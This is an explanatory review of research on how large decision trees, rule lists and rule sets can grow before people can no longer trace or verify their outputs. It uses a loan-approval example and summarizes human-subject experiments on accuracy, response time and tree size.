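# How large can a rule-based or logical model grow before people can no longer predict or check what it does?

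## What does it mean for a person to simulate a model?

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output for a given input, by hand and in reasonable time. The term comes from machine learning, where a model is a procedure, usually learned from data, that turns an input (the facts about a loan applicant, say) into an output (grant or refuse). A large neural network does this with too many multiplications and additions for anyone to follow by eye. Decision trees, rule lists and logical formulas use readable tests such as "is the debt above 40?". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) notes that these readable models are spreading in healthcare, finance and law because people there have to account for their decisions.

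A model can be hard to simulate even when each of its rules is easy to read. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model with 5,000 rules, which is much harder to simulate than a model with 5, even if every rule is just as plain. Experiments must determine where between 5 and 5,000 rules people lose track, and the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenter asks them to do.

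### One lending policy, written four ways

Suppose a lender uses these rules, with amounts in thousands:

1. If debt is above 40, refuse.
2. Else, if income is above 30 and the applicant is employed, grant.
3. Else, if the applicant has a guarantor, grant.
4. Else, refuse.

This is a rule list, a series of if-then rules that people read in order, where the first rule that applies determines the output. Because of the word "else", rule 3 grants a loan to an applicant with a guarantor only if rules 1 and 2 do not apply, although on its own it seems to grant one to anyone with a guarantor. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, point out that reading a later rule correctly therefore means including the negation of all the earlier ones. In full, rule 3 requires that debt is not above 40, that the applicant does not have both an income above 30 and a job, and that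 there is a guarantor.

A decision set (or rule set) drops the order, so that a person can read each rule alone. The debt condition then has to appear in every rule that grants a loan:

- If debt is 40 or less, income is above 30 and the applicant is employed, grant.
- If debt is 40 or less and the applicant has a guarantor, grant.
- Refuse anyone whom neither rule covers.

When rules have no order, two rules can apply to the same person and give different outputs, or no rule may apply. Lakkaraju and colleagues handled these cases, which made up 14 to 22 percent of the total depending on the dataset, with a tie-breaking procedure and a default output. They also trained their models to limit overlap between rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) object in *No silver bullet* that this training counts only overlaps among cases already in the data, so two rules may still conflict on a future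 case. In the loan example, a well-paid employee with a guarantor satisfies both granting rules, but the overlap is harmless because both give the same output.

A decision tree tests one condition at each branching point and gives its output at the end of the path, called a leaf. The loan tree first checks debt and refuses applicants whose debt is above 40. For the rest, it checks income. If income is above 30, it then checks employment and approves applicants who have a job. For everyone else, it checks whether they have a guarantor. The tree has to contain this last check twice, once for people with low incomes and once for people with a high income and no job.

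Finally, a logical formula joins statements that are true or false by AND, OR and NOT. Here the applicant gets a loan exactly when this is true:

NOT (debt above 40) AND ((income above 30 AND employed) OR guarantor)

The formula is the shortest of the four versions and the only one that a person has to work through from the innermost brackets outwards. All four give the same output for every possible applicant and differ only in the work the reader has to do.

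### Lipton's definition

The standard account of simulatability comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an essay on what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. Lipton suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters (in the loan example, the thresholds 40 and 30) and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

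An applicant might have a debt of 35, an income of 25 and a guarantor. The debt is not above 40, so rule 1 does not apply. The income is not above 30, so rule 2 does not apply either, whether or not the applicant has a job. Rule 3 requires a guarantor, and the applicant has one, so the reader reaches the output "grant" after checking three items on the application.

Lipton distinguishes two measures of a tree's size: the total number of questions and the number on any one path. The total may grow much faster. A tree that splits in two at every point down to a depth of 10 contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, yet each applicant meets only ten questions. A clerk could trace one applicant after another through such a tree, but would find it harder to take in the entire tree at once, which is Lipton's strictest sense of transparency.

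Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, including rule lists, trees and weighted sums. An unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton ran no experiment on this, but counting the steps shows that it can happen. A network with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output needs nine multiplications and a handful of other steps. A rule list may have a thousand lines, and the reader has to check all of them for an applicant to whom no rule applies. Researchers still tend to label whole types of model. Billa and colleagues, who compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets, place decision trees as a class under "simulatability", although by Lipton's argument only particular trees can earn that label. They use tree size as a stand-in for interpretability because human judgment of it is subjective.

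The word has a second current use, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs from explanations of the model. The paper also describes a recent practice of using language models in place of the people. A person working from an explanation has only partial information about the model, such as a written rationale, and has to guess the rest, whereas a reader of the loan list has the whole model and can go wrong only by misreading or miscalculating. Both uses apply when a small tree serves as an explanation of a neural network. Someone may follow the tree perfectly and still mispredict the network, because the tree's fidelity (how often it gives the same output as the network) is below 100 percent.

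### Tracing a case, changing it, and asking about all cases

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests that most later studies use in some form. In one, forward simulation, a person sees an input, along with the model or an explanation of it, and predicts the output. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong about the world. If the model's output for the applicant above is "grant", then "grant" is the correct prediction even if the applicant never repays the loan.

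In the other test, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different one. Two single changes would each turn this applicant's "grant" into "refuse": the debt rising above 40 or the guarantor withdrawing. A higher income would make no difference, since at 35 the applicant qualifies under rule 2 with a job and under rule 3 without one.

Some counterfactual questions are harder than others. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, showed people a slightly altered input and asked for the new output, which is in effect a second forward simulation. With decision trees, people did about as well on it as on the first. Lage and colleagues swapped one fact for another and asked whether a recommendation would go from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules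 or Weights?*, gave 340 people forward questions and a harder counterfactual task, in which they had to find an attribute whose change would flip the output. In the last two studies, people were less accurate on counterfactual questions than on forward ones. This makes sense for the search task, at least, because people must often try several changes and work through the model again for each one.

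A whole-model question concerns every possible input, so the reader has no single application to trace. One such question is whether an unemployed applicant can ever get a loan. Rule 2 requires a job, but Rule 3 does not, so an unemployed person with a debt of 40 or less and a guarantor gets the loan. That one example is enough to show that the answer is yes. For an unemployed applicant *without* a guarantor, the answer is no, and the reader has to rule out every way of getting a loan to establish it. This takes seconds with two granting rules, but as the model grows, the work can grow much faster than the work of tracing one case.

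Lakkaraju and colleagues used questions that fall between a single case and the whole model. They listed a few facts about a patient and asked whether people could "be absolutely sure" that the patient had a certain disease. Similarly, in the lender example, a reader who knows only that someone has a guarantor cannot be sure of a grant, because the debt might be above 40. To answer such questions, a reader has to consider all the ways of filling in the missing facts.

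The test that matters depends on who is checking. Slack and colleagues imagine a defense attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to verify the score (forward simulation) and to argue about how much a small change in the client's record would alter it (a counterfactual question). Someone looking for bias needs what Doshi-Velez and Kim call global understanding, which is knowledge of the patterns in the model as a whole. Correctly tracing many individual predictions may not provide it.

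Even for one case, a correct trace can give the wrong idea of the reasons for a decision. The applicant's path through the tree checks that debt is 40 or less, that income is 30 or less and that there is a guarantor, then grants the loan. An official who gave this path as an explanation would wrongly suggest that a low income helped, when anyone with a debt of 40 or less and a guarantor gets the loan, whatever their income. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that tree paths can contain any number of such redundant conditions, and that people will mostly fail to spot them without a computer's help.

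### Measures of size

Researchers describe the size of these models in several ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Questions on the longest path through a tree | 4 |
| Leaves | End points of a tree | 6 |
| Rules | If-then rules, leaving out the final "else" | 3 in the list, 2 in the set |
| Conditions per rule | Tests within one rule | 1, 2 and 1 in the list; 3 and 2 in the set |
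| Features | Properties of the input that the model uses | 4 |
| Operation count | Elementary steps needed for one input | 11 for the applicant above, using the tree |

A formula's depth is its number of levels of nesting. The loan formula has three, not counting the NOT, because it is an AND that contains an OR that contains another AND.

The number of conditions per rule is misleading for rule lists. A later rule applies only if the earlier ones fail, so Lakkaraju and colleagues count the conditions in the earlier rules as well. By that count, rule 3 has four conditions instead of one, which is more than the three in the set's longest rule.

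The operation count applies to neural networks as well as trees, so it can be used to compare the work of running each. Slack and colleagues obtained it by running models on a computer and recording each step. In their example, an input that stopped at depth 5 of a tree took 17 operations and one that reached depth 10 took 32. This works out to three operations for each branching point (fetch the value, check whether the path ends here, make the comparison) and two more at the end, which gives 11 for the three questions in the loan case. A person looking at a drawing of a tree doesn't experience checking whether the path ends as a separate step. Slack and colleagues tested whether the count nonetheless predicts human errors in a study with 1,000 participants.

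None of these figures accounts for what the reader already knows. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "cognitive chunk" for the basic unit of explanation a person takes in. A clinician may treat autism and ADHD as one idea, developmental disorders. A loan officer who thinks of "income above 30 and employed" as "steady earner" effectively has one condition to check in rule 2, while a newcomer has two.

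### Accuracy, chance and time

Studies most often report the share of correct answers, which is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. With two possible outputs, random guessing scores 50 percent on average. If the model refuses nine in ten of the test applicants, a participant who always answers "refuse" scores 90 percent without reading a single rule. Slack and colleagues chose their inputs to prevent this. Half of the original inputs and half of the altered inputs had the output "yes", and the output changed between the two in half of the pairs, so repeating the previous answer was no better than guessing at random. They then tested whether people beat 50 percent by more than chance would explain. Random guessing can produce a high score on a short test. On ten true-or-false questions, about one guesser in eighteen gets eight or more right.

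An average accuracy above chance can also hide two very different groups. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's classifications of time series from highlighted stretches of the curve. The material was artificial, so people could beat chance only if they had some grasp of the AI's rule. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than guessing. An average of 75 percent could come from a group in which half know the rule and half have no idea. Some of the accurate participants also described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. These people learned from highlights and had no written rule in front of them, but with trees and lists too, correct predictions are evidence of understanding rather than proof of it.

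Time is the second measure, and it trades off against accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to be accurate first and fast second. More complex rule sets then mostly took people longer, while accuracy showed no clear trend, and the researchers think their instruction caused this. So when accuracy stays flat as a model grows, people may be compensating by taking more time. Participants also rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, and those ratings largely moved with response time. People's ratings of their own understanding or confidence are less reliable. In the study by Baer and colleagues, self-ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, yet readers most need to notice that they are lost when explanations are faulty.

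### Why a limit needs conditions attached

Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough for the disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since ten rules and ten thousand rules are three orders of magnitude apart. Everyone agrees about the extreme cases. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined and still be too long for any person to follow.

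How large a model a person can simulate depends on the circumstances. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast decisions at a patient's bedside, which leave little time to study a model, with scientific work or an inquiry into discrimination, where the reader may be willing to spend hours. They also expect experts to accept, and perhaps prefer, a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know. Studies also differ in whom they include. Lage and colleagues excluded participants who failed the practice questions, more than half of those recruited, so their results describe people who were already comfortable with logic. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted less accurately when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it.

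How deep a tree can be also depends on how many errors its user will accept. Suppose a reader misjudges one question in fifty and any mistake spoils the trace. (This is a rough calculation, because real readers sometimes catch their mistakes and a wrong turn can still reach the right output by luck.) The chance of an error-free trace through n questions is then 0.98^n, which is 92 percent for the four questions on the loan tree's longest path and 82 percent for ten. A lender who needs nine traces in ten to be error-free can use a tree at most five questions deep, while one who accepts eight in ten can go to eleven.

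## How large a decision tree can people follow?

People with some training can trace one case through a tree of up to 11 leaves with very few mistakes. They do worse on tasks that involve several parts of the tree. Members of the public do worse than people with training, even with trees only two or three questions deep.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave 69 people an online survey of 98 questions. The respondents were data-mining and AI researchers from an institute in Slovenia, and staff and students from an informatics department in Croatia. Only eight of them had little or no experience with decision trees. Fifty-two answered every question, and the other 17 did only the first and easiest task.

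The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish by asking, for example, whether the animal has feathers or how many legs it has. The researchers chose animals because people perform better on familiar subjects. Their 11 trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7. Most questions had two possible answers, but some trees included questions with three or four.

Before each task, respondents had to answer a practice question correctly. After each task, they saw how they had done compared with the best, average and worst respondents. According to later interviews, this turned the survey into a competition. The scores therefore come from people who knew what to do and were trying hard.

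| Task | What people had to do | Correct | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Work out the tree's output for one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which facts would have to change, which would have to stay and which are irrelevant for the animal to get a different output | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class of animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
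| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The first task is forward simulation and the second is a counterfactual question. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) explained in an earlier paper on the survey's design, *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, that they added the other two because people also need to understand a model to check it against what they know and to learn something new from it. The times are only roughly comparable, since the explain task required one mouse click for each level of the tree and the others required a single click.

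The discover task comes closest to a question about the whole model. For this task the researchers built trees that send most members of a class to one leaf and a few odd ones to another. Most birds might end up at a leaf for animals that fly, for instance, and the flightless ones somewhere else. The respondent had to find both leaves, see which one held the minority, and name the fact that separated them. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the largest of these trees had only 11 leaves. (There were just eight such questions, on four trees, so the exact figure is less secure than the one for classifying.)

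### Question depth

Some questions about a large tree are easy because the answer lies near the top. Piltaver and colleagues measured this with "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer a question.

In the loan tree, an applicant with a debt of 50 is refused after the first question, so working out the output has a question depth of 1. The question depth is 3 for the applicant with a debt of 35, an income of 25 and a guarantor, and 4 for someone with a low debt, a high income and no job. The tree has a depth of 4, but only the last of these applicants requires the reader to answer four questions.

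The researchers compared questions that differed by one step in question depth but had the same number of leaves and the same branching. In the classify task, deeper questions took people significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them as significantly harder in 16 of 18. No other property of the trees had as strong an effect. Extra leaves also slowed people down, except when the answer was close to the root, because people could ignore the rest of the tree. In the validate and discover tasks, where people had to look at more of the tree, the number of leaves mattered almost as much as question depth.

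Accuracy did not change with question depth in the classify task, and it fell in the other three tasks, but the drop was not statistically significant. Small errors could still add up along a path without being detectable in these data. Suppose a reader misjudges 0.6 percent of the questions in a tree, which gives the observed 97.6 percent accuracy over a path of four questions. Accuracy would then be 99.4 percent for one question and 95.9 percent for seven. With 69 answers to each classify question, that means less than one wrong answer at depth 1 and about three at depth 7, a difference too small to detect. Either way, these readers misjudged far fewer than one in fifty of the questions in a tree.

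There is other evidence that people make more mistakes with larger models. Across all tasks, Piltaver and colleagues found that the share of correct answers started to fall once a question took more than about ten seconds or people rated it harder than "easy". Their 2014 paper also describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues on decision tables, trees and rules, in which inexperienced users answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as the models grew.

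Question depth doesn't count the paths a reader has to follow. To confirm that the loan tree refuses every applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor, a reader has to visit three leaves, at depths 1, 3 and 4. The question depth is 4, the same as for tracing a single applicant with a high income and no job, but checking all three leaves clearly takes more work. This may partly explain why the discover task was much harder than the classify task on trees of similar size.

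### Leaves, depth and how hard a tree looks

The 52 people who finished the survey also rated how hard each of the 11 trees was to comprehend, from "very easy" to "very difficult". The average difficulty rating rose with the number of leaves, with a correlation of 0.97 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). It was less closely correlated with the depth of the tree (0.57) and the number of branches at each point (0.17).

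These ratings fit with the results on question depth because they concern the whole tree and not a single path. However, the 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on only 11 trees, averages out differences between people, and reflects how hard the trees seemed rather than how many mistakes people made. On average, respondents did not rate any of the trees as "difficult", so the ratings cannot show at what point people stop understanding a tree.

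The evidence that depth matters little is weaker. Respondents compared two nine-leaf trees, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4. About a third saw no difference. Only 29 percent saw more than a slight difference, and they split about evenly over which tree was better. The researchers did not study depth in the four tasks with right and wrong answers because they could hardly vary it without also changing the number of leaves or the branching. Comparing two small trees also cannot establish that depth matters little in much larger ones.

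Piltaver and colleagues proposed measuring a tree by adding up the depths of all its leaves, with more weight on the leaves that matter more. For the loan tree, the depths are 1, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, which add up to 18 if all leaves count equally. If each leaf is weighted by the share of cases that reach it, the sum is the average number of questions per case. Suppose 60 percent of applicants have a debt above 40 and the rest are spread evenly over the other five leaves. The average is then just under two questions, about half the depth of the tree. Someone who mostly traces single cases would find this tree easier than one of the same size whose most common cases reach the deepest leaves.

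The unweighted sum of depths had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. A version that counts the branches at each point along the path had a correlation of 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by cases. None of the three correlated more strongly with the ratings than a simple count of leaves.

When a statement in the validate task contained a negation, people took longer, rated it as harder and made more mistakes. Negation had a larger effect than an extra level of question depth, more leaves or more branches. Within the range of sizes in this survey, someone checking a tree may therefore gain more from rephrasing the question than from pruning the tree.

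### Experts and students

Training made little difference to the easy tasks and a lot to the hard ones.

| Task | Data-mining experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | 99% correct | About three times as many errors |
| Explain | 96% correct | 83% correct |
| Validate | No difference between the groups | No difference between the groups |
| Discover | 89% correct | 64% correct |

The experts, who had doctorates in data mining, were also faster at classifying an animal. Their median time was 13 seconds, about two seconds less than the students'. The best students matched some of the best experts. All the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining, which was enough for them to trace a path through a tree. But they still got more than a third of the discover questions, which required finding patterns across paths, wrong.

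A tree may not be the best format for people with less computing experience. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a test in which 231 people predicted the actions of a computer-controlled agent. Overall, they predicted more accurately with a tree than with text, but participants with little computing experience did better with one of the text versions.

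### Smaller trees, lower scores

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested much smaller trees on members of the public. They used data on mushrooms and on wine, with six features for each, and trained a neural network to sort the items into two types. They called these "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about poisonous mushrooms. To explain the network, they gave some of the 340 participants a tree, others a list of weights to multiply and add, and the rest a mixture. The trees had a depth of 2 or 3. A two-way tree of depth 2 contains at most three questions, so it could not use all six features.

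Each participant predicted the network's output for 40 items, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory, and learned the right answer after each one. With the tree in view, people were right 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9 percent of the time for both, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

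The researchers found no significant difference between the simpler and the more complex explanations. This is weak evidence that depth does not matter, because the more complex explanations had only one more level and different people saw the two sizes.

At first sight these scores suggest that people have trouble with trees far smaller than the ones in the animal survey. Part of the shortfall comes from the design, however. Participants had to predict the network, and the researchers chose items on which the tree matched the network 90 percent of the time. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would therefore have scored 90 percent. If p is the share of items for which a person gives the tree's output, and people cannot tell when the tree is wrong, the expected score is

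0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

The second term accounts for people who get the right answer by accident because they misread the tree on an item it gets wrong. Solving for p gives about 86 percent for mushrooms and 81 percent for wine with the tree in view, and 67 percent from memory. These are estimates, since the feedback may have taught some people to overrule the tree when it was wrong.

Even the corrected figures are well below 97.6 percent. The two groups of readers had different training and used different kinds of trees. Most of the animal questions had yes-or-no answers, while people using the wine tree had to compare measurements with thresholds such as 11 percent alcohol. The data don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

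The general public would probably have done even worse, because the results describe only the 53 percent who passed a short comprehension test at the start. The researchers excluded the other 300 people.

### Changing the output

The participants then had to pick one feature of an item and change it just enough to flip the network's output. For wine, people with the tree succeeded 26.8 percent of the time, against 43.6 percent for people with the weights. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation.

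The low score for wine is weaker evidence that people struggle to read trees than it seems, because participants had to change the network's output, not the tree's. A tree and a network can agree on nine items in ten and still switch from one output to the other at different points. A participant might correctly see that the tree changes its output at 11 percent alcohol and move a wine from 10.9 to 11.1, but the network might not switch until 12. Participants were told to make the smallest possible change, which made this more likely. In the animal survey, which asked about the tree itself, people got 87.7 percent of the explain questions right.

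Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer simulation of their participants. When simulated readers of the wine tree moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, they flipped the tree's output 61 percent of the time but the network's only 33 percent. If real people behaved similarly, much of their failure came from using the tree as a stand-in for the network.

### How people work through a tree

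The simulation was based on interviews with 24 students, who thought aloud as they worked. When they could see the tree, they traced the path from the top, one threshold at a time. They tried to do the same from memory but sometimes recalled the wrong feature or number. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

When they had to change the output, some students always altered the feature at the top of the tree so that they didn't have to trace the path. Others altered the last feature on the path, because the neighbouring leaf usually had the opposite output. Some repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new item. In the loan tree, the first method works for any approved applicant, because raising the debt above 40 always leads to a refusal. It can fail for someone with a debt of 50, because lowering the debt only leads to the next question.

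The simulation treats a remembered tree as a collection of separate items in memory. For each question in the tree, a person has to store the feature, the threshold and where each branch leads, and for each leaf the output. How easily an item comes to mind depends on how often and how recently the person has used it:

activation = ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses) − mismatches + random noise

Here t is the time since each use, and a mismatch is a detail of the item that does not fit what the person is trying to recall. Without mismatches and noise, an item used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.3. If the person also used it 4 seconds ago, the sum becomes 0.1 + 0.5 and the activation rises to −0.5. Recall fails when the activation is below a level that differs from person to person. When a feature appears at two places in the tree, a person trying to recall one of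 its thresholds may recall the other instead.

This account helps explain why trees are hard to memorize. A full tree of depth 2 has three questions and four leaves, so a person must remember 16 items: three features, three thresholds, six branches and four outputs. At depth 3 there are 36. Tracing one path requires remembering only 7 items at depth 2 and 10 at depth 3, but forgetting one of them can be enough to lose the path.

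People may simplify a decision tree in their heads when they use it. In an experiment reported in *Comparing Human Use of Fast & Frugal Tree with Machine-Learning Tree*, participants learned a tree for rating cars and then used it from memory. Some learned a tree built by a standard learning algorithm, and others learned a "fast and frugal" tree, in which every question has an answer that leads directly to an output. According to preliminary results, the fast and frugal tree may be easier to use even when both trees have the same number of features. The people who succeeded with the standard tree had mentally reduced it to something like a fast and frugal tree.

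Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated a reader who chooses between methods by weighing the chance of being right against the time each method takes. According to the simulation, when the tree was the only explanation, about 43 percent of attempts to change an output repeated an earlier change, which was quick but usually wrong. After the researchers fitted the simulation to each participant, it closely reproduced average prediction accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions.

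The simulation is a poor guide to larger trees, though. For each path, it adds up how far the item's values lie from the thresholds, and a larger total makes the answer quicker and more certain. This makes sense for one question, since it is easier to tell that 13 percent alcohol is above a threshold of 11 than that 11.1 percent is. But every further question adds to the total, so a longer path makes the simulated reader more certain. The only drawbacks of depth in the simulation are reading time and memory failures.

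### Where the tested sizes end

A more recent experiment tested people but does not clearly show how large a tree they can follow. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gave 50 participants a tree that imitates a neural network playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants answered four questions about which move the tree would make, then rated how much they trusted it. The paper charts their answers, response times and ratings but does not state an overall accuracy.

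The paper also does not make clear how large a tree the participants saw. It prints the tree cut to a depth of 3 "for readability", but its game-playing results come from the full tree. The feature values in the four questions run into the thousands, while those in the paper's worked example for the printed tree are all below 20.

In the worked example, anyone can follow the tree's steps correctly without learning whether the player is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The tree's 16 features are numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and they have no known meaning. One path leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08.

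Developers often limit a tree's depth without testing that limit on people. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees of depth at most 4 with trees of depth up to 20, using only computer tests. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations had well over the five to nine conditions that the paper cites as a suggested limit of human understanding. That limit may not apply to someone who can see the tree, because a reader tracing a case can forget each answer on reaching the next question. This may be why respondents in the animal survey classified cases at a question depth of 7 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

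Another approach is to predict how well people will understand a particular tree. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to train people to recognize cases of suspected cancer. More rules gave people more knowledge but could also overload them. Comprehension varied with the characteristics of the tree, and the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension and select the most suitable tree. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, selecting trees this way improved people's understanding and their classifications.

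Among trees of a stated size, the most leaves for which these experiments report accuracy is 11 and the greatest depth is 7, both in the animal survey. Slack and colleagues also had participants trace trees, but related errors to operation counts instead of tree size. Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small so that the text would stay readable, argued that people rarely use large trees in practice, and warned against applying the results to larger ones. Even their deepest tree had few leaves for its depth. A tree that splits in two at every point has 128 leaves at a depth of 7, more than ten times as many as they tested.

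People could probably still trace one case through a tree with 128 leaves if they could find their way around the page, because the path would be no longer than those in the survey. There is no similar reason to think they could answer questions that involve many leaves, since students got 36 percent of the discover questions wrong even on trees with 11 leaves or fewer.

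## How do longer rule lists and rule sets affect speed and accuracy?

For people who are comfortable with logic and have no time limit, adding rules to an unordered set mainly makes their answers slower. In the largest study, such people took eight or nine seconds longer per question with 10 rules than with 2, and they were not clearly less accurate. An earlier study by the same team did find that accuracy fell. When "else" puts the rules in order, some questions become harder even for people who can program.

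### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues wrote their decision sets by hand to vary one kind of complexity at a time. Each set described what an alien likes to eat or which drugs it needs. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding while the weather is sunny, should get either spices or both vegetables and grains. Participants saw three facts about the alien, looked for the rule that applied, and used a short dictionary to see which foods belonged to each food group (bagels are grains, for example).

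The researchers ran three experiments, each with a food version and a medical version. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same work, lists what they varied and held constant.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 2, 5 or 10 rules; 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output | Each fact about the alien appears three times in the rules |
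| Chunks | 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, either named or written out in full | 4 rules, 3 output terms |
| Repetition | Each fact appears 2, 3, 4 or 5 times | 6 rules, 3 output terms |

An output term is one item in a rule's recommendation, so the rule about the calm alien has three: spices, vegetables and grains.

The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each of the six experiments, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and six who spent more than five minutes on a single question. Participants answered forward simulation, counterfactual and verification questions. In the verification questions, they checked whether a suggested meal or drug fitted the rules.

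### The cost of each addition

| Addition | Extra time per question | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 s | None detected |
| One more term in every output | 1.6 to 2.4 s | Possible small loss |
| One more chunk | 5.9 to 6.0 s | None detected |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 7.9 to 13.0 s | None detected |
| One more appearance of each fact | 0.9 to 1.9 s, not significant | None detected |

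The ranges cover the food and medical versions. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, the effects of rules and output terms on time were statistically significant in only one version.

Extra rules probably slowed people only a little because they could skip most of them. In the size experiment, each fact about the alien appeared three times however long the set was, so a longer set mainly added lines that were irrelevant to the case. The interface also printed the conditions in blue, which made them easy to scan. Going from two output terms per rule to five added about 17 terms to a set of average length, but people took only five to seven seconds longer, which also suggests skipping.

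Every question was designed to require all the chunks, so participants could not skip any. This may explain much of the gap between one second for a rule and six for a chunk. The chunks were also unfamiliar. In an earlier version of the study, for example, "windy" stood for an alien that was checking the news or coughing. Someone new to this meaning has to look it up and work it out. The six seconds therefore apply to new definitions, and familiar ones might take less time.

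People were faster when a condition was written out inside the rule than when a short name replaced it. The researchers had expected names to save time because they make the rule shorter. One explanation they offer is that people would rather work out the answer from one long line than from two short ones.

"None detected" does not rule out a modest loss of accuracy. Judging by the published estimates and p-values, the results in one of the versions are compatible with a fall from 90 percent correct with 2 rules to about 86 percent with 10. In both versions, accuracy fell by an estimated amount of about that size between two output terms and five, although neither estimate was significant after correction.

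The type of question mattered more than the number of rules. In the size experiment, counterfactual questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, a bigger increase than adding eight rules caused. Accuracy was also much lower. According to the fitted model, someone who got 90 percent of the forward questions right would get only 62 to 69 percent of the counterfactual ones right, when guessing between the two possible answers would score 50 percent.

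### Why the cost showed up as time

People working through a set of rules decide when to stop checking. If they care most about being right, they keep reading until they feel sure, which takes longer with a longer set. If they have to stop early, they make mistakes because they haven't finished checking.

Having more rules to check can slow readers down or, if their time is limited, cause more errors. Suppose a reader checks one rule per second and each rule is equally likely to be the one that applies. With no time limit, the reader answers every question correctly with either 5 or 10 rules, but takes longer with 10. With a five-second limit, the reader still answers every question correctly with 5 rules, but finds the right rule among 10 only half the time. If the questions are yes-or-no and the reader guesses on the other half, the average score with 10 rules is 75 percent.

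Telling participants to put accuracy first is close to giving them no time limit. Lage and colleagues report that accuracy was much lower in pilot studies where they asked for quick answers or set a time limit. As time ran out, people guessed rather than risk giving no answer. The researchers expect that, under a time limit, the factors that affected response time in the main study would affect accuracy instead. The flat accuracy in that study is therefore weak evidence that a lender's clerks would stay accurate with longer rules if they had two minutes per application.

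The response times also come only from correct answers, so they leave out people who got lost in a long set and answered wrongly.

### An earlier study that found more mistakes

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same team's first round of experiments, which used only verification questions and sets of 2, 6 or 10 rules. Each extra rule added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, three times as much as in the later study, so going from 2 rules to 10 added 26 to 30 seconds.

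Accuracy fell by about 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points for each extra rule, or 9 to 14 points between 2 rules and 10, if the study's estimates are read as direct changes in the share of correct answers. The researchers concluded that complexity had little effect on accuracy. They describe the estimates as coming from a logistic regression, in which such small numbers would mean a negligible change. But a logistic regression on about a thousand answers could not produce estimates nearly so precise. The numbers do make sense as direct changes, which would make the loss substantial. In one of the two versions, it was statistically significant even after correction for the number of tests.

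The difference between the two rounds may come from who took part. The first analysis included 452 of 600 recruits (75 percent), while the later one included 41 percent. People in the later analysis had to pass practice questions of all three types, including the difficult counterfactual ones, so those who remained could probably handle 10 rules without trouble. The later study also fixed how often each fact appeared, which may have made the extra rules easier to skip.

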